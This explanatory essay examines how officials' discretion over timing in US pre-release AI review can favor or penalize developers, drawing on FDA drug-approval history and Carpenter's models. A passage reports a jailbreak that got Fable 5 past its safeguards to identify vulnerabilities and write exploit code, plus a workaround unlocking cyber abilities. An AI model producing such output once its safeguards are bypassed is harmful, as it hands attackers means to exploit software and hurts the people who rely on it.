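# Political Favoritism and Timing Distortions in Pre-Release AI Review

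## What pre-release review is and why its timing matters

In pre-release review, a government body examines a product before it reaches the market. Sometimes the review is required by law. For example, no company may sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Sometimes it is voluntary, at least in name. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), AI developers can give the US government access to models whose cyber capabilities pass a set threshold for up to 30 days before other selected organizations receive them. The order creates no licensing requirement.

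Any such review gives officials discretion over whom to review, how long to take, what to ask for and what to decide. An official can help or hurt a firm without using the more obvious power to refuse approval, because a firm that wins approval can still lose its market if the approval comes late.

The strictest form of pre-release review is approval regulation. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter defines it as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its new product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. A fee or a form that every new business must file does not qualify, because the decision does not depend on test results.

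Two disasters shaped American drug approval law. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze ingredient, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. The FDA's approval power had a time limit from the start. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, recounts that the 1938 law gave the agency only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

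### How the FDA's review clock runs

Today's clock rests on a bargain. Drug companies pay user fees, which supply over half of the FDA's drug review budget, and the agency commits itself to dates in return, as the former FDA official Grail Sipes explains in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA’s Drug Review Process*. The commitments now in force are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review runs like this:

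1. The company submits an application, which should be complete, with full reports of the main trials and a list of every clinical site and factory.
2. The FDA takes 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, or "file" it. It can refuse an incomplete one.
3. The clock starts at the end of those 60 days. The goal date, by which the FDA has committed itself to act, falls ten months later for a standard review. It falls six months later for a priority review, which goes to drugs for serious conditions that may improve on existing treatments. Counted from submission, that is about twelve months or eight.
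4. The FDA sends a letter that either approves the drug or sets out the specific deficiencies. The company can fix them and resubmit, and the agency then aims to answer within two months if the changes are small and six if they are large.

The FDA aims to meet each goal date in 90 percent of cases. For applications and other submissions from fiscal year 2024, it met or exceeded that level on all ten of its review goals. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that the proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032 leave the goals for new drug applications unchanged. However, a goal date only commits the FDA to act by then, and it can do so by sending a letter of deficiencies instead of an approval.

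Even deadlines this explicit leave the FDA room for judgment, and its decisions can shift them by months. Granting priority status shortens the review by four months. If a company submits a major new study or reanalysis during the review, the FDA may push the goal date back by three months, once per review cycle. Classifying a resubmission as large instead of small adds four months to its review.

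A company can also insist that the FDA file an application it has refused. The original goal date then applies, but the company gives up its mid-review and late-review meetings, and the FDA generally ignores new material. The FDA reviews any later resubmission only as resources permit, without a goal date.

### Why a delay is a decision

Sales of FDA priority review vouchers show how much companies will pay for a faster review. The FDA awards a voucher with certain approvals, including those for rare childhood diseases. The holder can use it to cut another drug's review from ten months to six, or sell it. Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* lists three sales in 2026, at $180 million, $200 million and $205 million. Egetis Therapeutics has since agreed to sell a voucher, granted in September 2026, for $190 million. These prices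 work out to between $45 million and $51 million for each of the four months saved. An ordinary applicant would probably value a month at less. The buyers are presumably firms with a drug they expect to sell well, and fears that the program would end had pushed prices up from an earlier norm of around $100 million.

When rivals are close behind, which firm is delayed matters most. In an invented example, one firm (the leader) is ready to release a product four months before its only rival. The leader earns $60 million a month while it sells alone and $25 million a month once the rival arrives. The table gives the leader's revenue over the twelve months from its planned release date.

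| What the reviewer does (invented figures) | Leader's revenue |
|---|---|
| Holds neither firm | $440 million |
| Holds both firms for one month | $415 million |
| Holds only the leader for one month | $380 million |
| Holds only the rival for one month | $475 million |
| Holds only the leader for four months | $200 million |

A one-month delay for everyone costs the leader $25 million. Delaying only the leader for a month costs it $60 million, while delaying only the rival earns the leader an extra $35 million. The choice of which firm to delay for a month is therefore worth $95 million to the leader, even though the reviewer has refused neither firm. A four-month delay for the leader alone eliminates its lead.

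The same delay can also hurt a small company much more than a large one. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, points out that a delay to one product may cripple a start-up, while an established company can more easily withstand the lost cash flow and investors' worries.

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it has to list the drug's deficiencies in writing, and the company can answer them. A company waiting on a slow review gets no comparable document, and afterwards there may be little to examine except the dates the review began and ended.

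Courts offer limited help when an agency misses a review deadline. Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs (cheaper copies of approved ones), asked a federal appeals court to make the FDA decide 23 of its applications, which were subject to a 180-day statutory deadline. Barr said its past applications had taken 336 days on average. The FDA put the average at 262 days, but expected some pending applications to take between 389 and 669. Writing for the court in *In Re Barr Laboratories, Inc*, Williams (1991) found that the agency had broken the deadline but ordered no remedy, reasoning that if Barr went first, every other applicant would just have to wait a little longer.

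Proof that the FDA had singled Barr out might have changed the result. Barr alleged this only in its reply brief, and Williams called the claim vague and secondhand. A firm in Barr's position probably could not do much better, because the agency holds the files that would show how it treated the firm's competitors.

Delay can still be legitimate, and a long wait may be what the public should want. In Carpenter's 2004 model, approval is hard to reverse and waiting brings information, so a careful regulator keeps reviewing for a while even after the product's apparent benefits exceed its apparent dangers.

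### Favoritism, innocent delay and the appearance of bias

Suppose two firms submit similar products in the same week and one waits four months longer for a decision. The firm that waited longer will suspect favoritism, which is better treatment of an applicant for reasons unrelated to the product's risks and benefits.

Sworn testimony suggests that favoritism does affect the timing of reviews. Pink Sheet's *Former FDAer Chang Says Favoritism Was "Common" in Generic Drug Division* reports a 1989 affidavit by Charles Chang, a former branch chief at the FDA. Chang admitted taking part in the favoritism and described numerous requests to take applications out of turn or approve them as soon as possible. The testimony also included allegations that the division lacked policies and recordkeeping, which would have made the practice hard for outsiders to detect.

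The same four months can also have an innocent cause. One application may raise harder scientific questions, or the regulator may know one of the firms better. In Carpenter's 2004 model, every firm has equal political influence, but firms with more past submissions still get quicker decisions on average because the regulator is less uncertain about them. Carpenter concludes that the usual evidence that regulators serve big firms is often "observationally equivalent" to evidence for other explanations, meaning the data would look the same either way.

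The appearance of bias is a separate matter because it depends on what outsiders can see. The FDA's national priority vouchers promised chosen drugs a review in one to two months. They attracted suspicion partly because the agency kept its records of each selection internal, as the Petrie-Flom Center noted in March 2026. By November the program was on hold, according to *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026). Such secrecy does not prove a bad motive, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell an honest official from a dishonest one.

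Capture is a bigger accusation than favoritism, and people make it too easily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, a critic has to:

- say what the public interest was, in terms that evidence could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
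- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that a regulation benefits the industry is not enough to prove capture, since the benefit could come from a mistake, coincidence, or a side effect of good regulation. Carpenter and Moss concede that this high standard may miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains from the regulation, but less than it should.

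An agency that reviews one well-connected firm's model faster than its competitors' models has shown favoritism, even if the industry as a whole loses as a result.

### How far the drug comparison carries over to AI

Distinguishing these explanations requires data, and drug review has an unusual amount. Each application has a submission date and a decision date, and researchers can use the FDA's priority ratings to compare similar applications. The FDA counted 3,691 completed actions for its fiscal 2024 group, including resubmissions and changes to drugs already on sale. Economists and political scientists have studied drug review since at least the 1970s.

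The record is incomplete because failed applications are much less visible than successful ones. Carpenter cites a 1995 government estimate that the FDA turned down 40 to 50 percent of new drug applications, but adds that nobody can know the rate for certain. A study of only approved drugs provides little information about firms that waited and never got approval.

AI review has no comparable history, so its designers borrow from drug review. In a 2024 essay that he calls a preliminary draft, Carpenter examines how much they can borrow, and several of his conclusions are discouraging.

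The first difficulty is defining the product. Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so reviewers can pool thousands of cases. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have less clear boundaries. Developers can adapt an existing model at low cost by training a small number of added parameters (low-rank adaptation), and models may come to build other models. If the law treats every variant as a new product, reviewers will have too many to examine carefully and will miss real dangers. A narrow definition of a new product lets dangerous variants escape review entirely. The definition also affects timing, because whoever classifies an update as a new product makes the firm wait again.

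Models also change after release. A great many companies may build on a model, and they can alter it in ways that add risk. Licensed prescribers, insurers and liability suits restrain how people use approved drugs. Carpenter found no system of restraints as developed for AI.

Harm is harder still. Insurers have a simple formula for the total harm up to time *t*:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the harm from one event. Statisticians have long experience with liver damage from medicines, so they can estimate how often it occurs and what follows. Carpenter argues that there is little basis for estimating the harm from even one AI catastrophe. In Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. With AI, they may not even be able to list all the possible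 events.

One reply is that AI testing is meant to find a model's weak points by attacking it, much as regulators stress-test a bank's finances, and not to resemble a clinical trial. Carpenter takes the point seriously but knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product can be released. Someone would still have to work out which test results would allow a model's release.

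AI looks easier to regulate through approval in one respect, because few companies can afford to build frontier models. *Certified Safe* cites this as a reason to think approval regulation could work. Carpenter agrees that fewer producers would make it more feasible, but cautions that cheap adaptation could bring in many smaller ones.

Favoritism in a review system is hard to detect when a handful of developers have only a few major releases each, because there will not be enough cases to average out the differences between products. Reviewers, meanwhile, will always know whose model they are reviewing and which competitor gains if it is delayed.

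Carpenter's objections are mostly about whether a regulator can find the right products and measure their risks. They don't weaken the incentives around delay, and the uncertainty about harm probably strengthens those incentives. When nobody agrees on how much testing is enough, an official can always ask for one more test, and both the firm and a court will have trouble telling whether the request was caution or a favor to a competitor.

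## Where officials exercise discretion in US AI review

A company preparing to release a frontier AI model in the United States knows much less about its review than a company awaiting an FDA drug decision, which knows the agency's goal date. Several offices may have a say in the AI review, the threshold for review is secret, and the White House has not published the procedure.

The government was testing AI models before Executive Order 14409. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They left out some frontier developers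 and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The order gave the security agencies a larger role and officials a part in choosing a model's first users.

### What the order leaves to officials

The process applies only to covered frontier models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models those are. The director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but none of them can veto the decision. Under the order published in the Federal Register, agencies measure cyber capabilities through a classified benchmarking process and share their assessments with developers "as appropriate." One developer could learn roughly where the threshold lies while its competitor has to guess. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model it is still building, but officials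 have no deadline for answering.

An official who wanted to help a firm could find that its model falls just short of the threshold, which would exempt the model from testing. Outsiders would struggle to challenge the finding because they can't see the threshold or the score.

The developer formally decides when access starts. But access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and the two sides may disagree about them. If talks over these terms stall, there is no deadline comparable to the FDA's 60-day limit for accepting an application.

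Under the order's best-known provision, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners." Public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the partners. The press often misstates the 30-day limit. CyberScoop, for instance, reported that developers would share models up to 30 days before public release, while a legal summary on Mondaq describes the limit correctly.

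Suppose a developer asks on March 1 whether its new model is covered. The NSA takes three weeks to answer, and settling the access terms takes another week. The government tests the model for the full 30 days. Trusted partners then use it for two weeks while officials raise further questions. The public gets the model on May 12, 72 days after the developer first asked, without anyone having broken the 30-day limit.

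The order also does not specify what happens if testing runs past 30 days. The developer could presumably go ahead, since the scheme is voluntary, but it would be defying agencies that have other powers over it. It could not enforce the limit in court because, under Section 5, the order creates no enforceable rights. By contrast, when Barr Laboratories sued the FDA over late decisions, a statute set the deadline.

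Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which could justify choosing many organizations. Each choice affects competition in both the developer's market and the customer's. The developer gets to serve important customers early, and the customer gets access before its competitors to a powerful tool for finding software flaws.

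The order sets no penalty for a developer who declines to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that limit applies only to what officials do under Section 3, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days after the president signed the order.

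### The 90-day draft

The White House had planned a longer review. In May 2026, it showed companies a draft that asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Participation was voluntary in that version too. The NSA and the Treasury Department were among the agencies that would have tested the models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

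President Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI and crypto czar in March, had phoned him that day to object. Fortune (2026) also named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as leaders of the last-minute push against it, and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favored the voluntary system. Trump gave a different account, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and also pointing to China (The Washington Times, 2026).

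Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build AI models, objected to the draft, and the order that Trump signed on June 2 shortened the review window to 30 days. A shorter window helps every developer, including the two that supported the longer one, so if the objectors did get their way, that is better evidence of industry influence over policy than of favoritism toward one firm. Even if nobody had telephoned him, Trump could also have wanted a shorter review because he was worried about Chinese competition.

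The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it appears, because the draft's period ended at release, while the final order's ends when trusted partners get the model. A long partner stage could add back much of the time before release.

The public evidence consists of Trump's remarks and press reports about the lobbying. No published document connects a particular conversation to a change in the text.

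### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models with the same underlying model on June 9, a week after the signing. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department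 had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, as Just Security explains. Using one to restrict access to an AI model was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that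 Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises similar doubts. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Commerce can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

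On June 26, Commerce let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In the June 30 letter, Commerce based its decision partly on Anthropic's promises, including one to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Because these conditions apply to only one company, they give officials another way to treat competitors differently.

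#### The security reason

Officials had good reason to worry. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak of Fable 5 had unlocked those abilities, hundreds of millions of people could have used them. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but accepts that the public record supports the claim of a risk involving foreign military intelligence services.

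FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the fullest account of the government's position, mostly from unnamed officials. They said Anthropic brushed off the first warnings and could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously. Multiple sources said the government had told the company that this launch would be the first test case for the new order. FOX Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

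Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. A source close to the company told FOX Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as the jailbreak, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

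If Anthropic's tests are right, pulling Fable 5 did little for security, because anyone could have done the same things with models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the government has not published an assessment that outsiders could compare with the company's. Anthropic also had more than two weeks to study the report before publishing its results. An official who had just learned of a possible jailbreak could reasonably have acted first and investigated afterwards.

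Anthropic changed the product by training a new safety classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The concession shows that officials got something for the delay, but it doesn't prove that the original safeguards were inadequate.

#### The case for retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The dispute began in February over the terms on which the company would supply AI for classified systems. The administration has since gone to court to defend its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk." OpenAI signed its own classified contract the day after the government moved against Anthropic. This account comes from a critic, the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration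 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, describes the administration's conduct as retaliation against a company that had set limits on the use of its technology.

No public document ties the contract dispute to the export controls, although the dispute supplies a motive and the lack of explanation in the June 12 letter increased suspicion. Anyone who argues that the controls were retaliation also has to explain why Commerce reversed itself within three weeks while the legal fight continued. In September, FedScoop was still describing tensions with the Pentagon, while Anthropic was already offering government customers a newer model, Fable 5.1. The controls could still have been a brief punishment, especially if their purpose was to win promises about future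 releases. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Amazon's role raises a separate suspicion that a company can use a private warning to get another firm's product pulled. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to the committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Fable 5, so Amazon also stood to lose business from the shutdown. That makes a plot against Anthropic less likely, but the public would need to see the government's assessment and its date to know whether officials checked Amazon's claim before acting on it.

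### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

Two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, its next model, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

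Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told employees officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. About 20 companies got the model on June 26. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. In its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, though it also objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

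The wider release came on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that US government leadership had first given it a green light. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the government and the leading companies as negotiating public access case by case.

A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's published results lend this some support. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, the strongest GPT-5.6 model was competitive with an earlier preview version of Mythos, with about a third as much output. But OpenAI also found that the model did not build a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and judged it to be below the "critical" level in its own safety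 framework.

The request to OpenAI weakens the idea that officials targeted only Anthropic, since OpenAI lost the open launch it had planned. But officials treated OpenAI more gently. OpenAI received the request during a month of talks and waited 13 days between its limited and general releases. Anthropic received a binding order on a Friday evening, three days after its launch, and its main product was offline for 19 days.

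Favoritism could explain that difference, but so could the circumstances. Anthropic's model was already in public use when the jailbreak report arrived, so officials could no longer ask for a slower launch, while OpenAI's model was still unreleased. The commercial effects were also mixed. OpenAI had no competition from Fable 5 between June 12 and July 1, but Fable 5 was then on the open market for eight days before GPT-5.6 was.

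Both episodes took place while agencies were still designing the process. The order gave them until August 1 to write the framework and set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and officials restricted GPT-5.6 before that deadline. The order assigned the system's design to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with the White House offices and Commerce consulting, but the consulting offices took the lead in public. In June a White House office made the request to OpenAI, and Commerce issued its own order to Anthropic. A developer could not have known from the first order's text whose approval it needed to release a model.

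### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the framework with company representatives, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to make it public. The companies entitled to see the details included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to an account carried by the AI Now Institute. Small developers outside the group could not read the rules.

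Some secrecy is defensible, since the order requires a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and a foreign intelligence service could learn something from the threshold. But the order does not classify the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them to everyone. The official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented.

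Critics of the secrecy hold a range of political views. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups also signed, warns that a lack of accountability would reduce public trust in the government. The Next Web observed that the signatories disagree about almost everything else in technology policy.

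Protect Democracy tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It filed its request on August 7 and sued on September 1. The defendants were the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI, along with the Commerce and Treasury departments. By mid-September the group had narrowed its request to four subjects:

- the framework itself;
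- the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse;
- the documents identifying trusted partners;
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, on its AI pre-release review framework. Its letter came with an index describing each record (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

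| Withheld records | Date | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity information law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying approved trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity information law, confidential business information |

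In the index, the government said it withheld the 28 messages because officials had derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. Companies therefore seem to propose customers for officials to approve. The messages begin the day before OpenAI's limited launch and Anthropic's partial return, and continue for almost seven weeks after the framework was completed. A judge could privately compare them with the customer lists to see which organizations officials left out.

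The only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority is the draft order of May 24, written three days after Trump called off the signing. The government's use of the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information, is also hard to reconcile with the official's August remark. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

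Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions among the documents it reviewed for its November 6 report. The October 30 letter appears to be the latest significant disclosure, and it revealed none of the framework's contents.

Much less is public about how officials reviewed the models that followed. By September, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released Astra. The September dates in the index show that officials were still approving partners for at least one covered model, but the government has not disclosed which models the messages concerned. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could see it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the new procedure treated companies more evenly than the improvised one did in June.

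### How voluntary the system is

The government can point out that the order imposes no duty to submit a model, no penalty for staying out and no license requirement. Officials can also argue that they used separate, existing powers against Anthropic because of a specific risk, and that OpenAI agreed to a short delay. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

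Kessler also gave the system's critics their best evidence when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next frontier lab to come forward. He replied that any company straying from the order's pathway now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets its models. Reminding companies of this power makes participation less voluntary, even if he never uses it.

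The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise." It dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the informal version is worse in some ways. A formal regulator has to decide on technical grounds, explain itself and allow appeals, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back. Cato expects companies that refuse testing to face retaliation. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It imagines a president who secretly approves one political party as a trusted partner but not the other, or who holds back a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the examples are useful mainly because the current system would leave little public evidence if one had.

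Members of Congress raised similar objections at Kessler's hearing. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

The order's promise not to create licensing covered only Section 3, and Commerce relied on export law for the export controls, so the Center for American Progress overreaches in calling the controls a stark contradiction of that promise. Cato's prediction about companies that refuse testing also gets limited support from the Anthropic case. By its own account, Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which suggests that taking part does not protect a company from a sudden shutdown. The case is weaker evidence about what happens to a company that stays out, and there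 is no clear public example of a developer refusing outright.

GPT-5.6 fits the licensing description better. Officials tested the model, approved its first customers and cleared it for general release, and OpenAI waited for that clearance. In Carpenter's terms, this comes close to approval regulation, but no law required the approval and no published standard governed it. OpenAI could have refused in theory, but Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, and OpenAI would have been foolish to ignore that. Fear cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, however, because it began before the shutdown, according to Axios' source.

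The table lists the points where an official could help or hurt a developer and the evidence an investigator might later find.

| Decision | Possible favor or penalty | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a covered frontier model? | Place a favored firm's model below the threshold; tell one firm more about the threshold than another | Classified test results and a ruling by the NSA director; no requirement to publish either |
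| When does access start? | Answer one firm quickly; prolong talks over another's access terms | Correspondence held by the agency and the developer |
| How long does testing last? | Finish early for one firm; use all 30 days, or ask for more, with another | No public start or end date |
| Who becomes a trusted partner? | Approve one developer's customers faster; give one customer a tool before its competitors | Messages to AI labs, which the government has withheld |
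| When can the public have the model? | Extend or shorten the partner stage, which has no limit | Company announcements and press reports; no formal decision that the order requires |
| What happens to a developer who declines, or whose safeguards fail? | Ignore the problem, make a quiet request or impose export controls | For export controls, a private letter to the company; for a request, possibly nothing |
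| On what terms do officials lift a restriction? | Ask one firm for promises that its competitors do not have to make | A letter to the company, plus whatever the company chooses to announce |

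## How public pressure changes the length of a review

A reviewer who is free to keep testing has to decide when to stop. Carpenter's 2004 model of drug review treats this as an optimal stopping problem. In the basic model, the regulator wants to keep its reputation for safety while patients and companies press it to hurry. This alone makes some reviews much shorter than others, even though the regulator takes no bribes and has no favorite firms.

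### When a regulator should stop testing

In the model, each product harms people at a true rate, μ, which the regulator does not know. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here z(t) is random noise that averages zero, and σ sets its strength. A dangerous product builds up harm faster than a safe one, but noise can hide the difference for a while. The regulator starts from the average danger of similar products and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each extra week reduces the regulator's uncertainty by less than the week before.

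Approval brings the regulator a political reward, which Carpenter calls the approval payoff. The payoff grows with the number of people who have the disease. It also grows with a "political multiplier," the number of citizens who will press the agency for each patient, including relatives and allies in patient associations and the media. A reward is worth less the later it comes, so the regulator loses more from each week of waiting when the payoff is bigger.

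The regulator approves a product once its estimated danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict early on, when there is still a lot to learn, and loosens as uncertainty shrinks. Carpenter proves that a larger payoff and familiarity with the firm both shorten the expected review of products that win approval. He also proves that some products never win approval because the regulator, which has no power to reject them, never finishes reviewing them.

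An invented example with round numbers shows how pressure works. A product is dangerous with probability 10 percent. Each week of testing exposes a dangerous product with probability 25 percent and never raises a false alarm about a safe one. If the regulator finds a danger, it blocks the product. Releasing a dangerous product costs 100, and each week of waiting costs 1. Another week of testing is then worth

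(probability of danger) × 0.25 × 100

and the regulator should keep going as long as this exceeds the waiting cost. At the start it equals 2.5, so the first week is worth its price.

If 100 of 1,000 such products are dangerous, the first week exposes 25 of them. The remaining 975 products include 75 dangerous ones, so the probability that any one of them is dangerous is 75/975, or 7.7 percent. Each further week exposes a quarter of the dangerous products that remain.

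| Clean weeks so far | Dangerous products among those left | Probability of danger | Value of another week | Test again if a week costs 1? | Test again if a week costs 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 2.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 75 of 975 | 7.7% | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 56 of 956 | 5.9% | 1.47 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 42 of 942 | 4.5% | 1.12 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 32 of 932 | 3.4% | 0.85 | No | No |

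With a waiting cost of 1, the regulator stops after four clean weeks and accepts a 3.4 percent risk. If public pressure doubles the waiting cost to 2, the regulator stops after one clean week and accepts a 7.7 percent risk. The value of testing falls with every clean week, so once a week isn't worth its waiting cost, no later week will be either, and the regulator only has to look one week ahead.

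The extra pressure cuts three weeks from the review and raises the number of dangerous products released from 32 to 75 per 1,000. The products are the same and the regulator is as honest as before, but an outsider who compared a one-week review with a four-week review of an identical product might call the difference favoritism.

### Patient groups, newspapers and review times

In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter tested this idea on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. He used duration analysis, which estimates how likely a drug still under review is to be approved at each moment, and how that likelihood varies with features of the disease it treats. The method can also use unfinished reviews, since a review that has run for 30 months without a decision will last at least that long.

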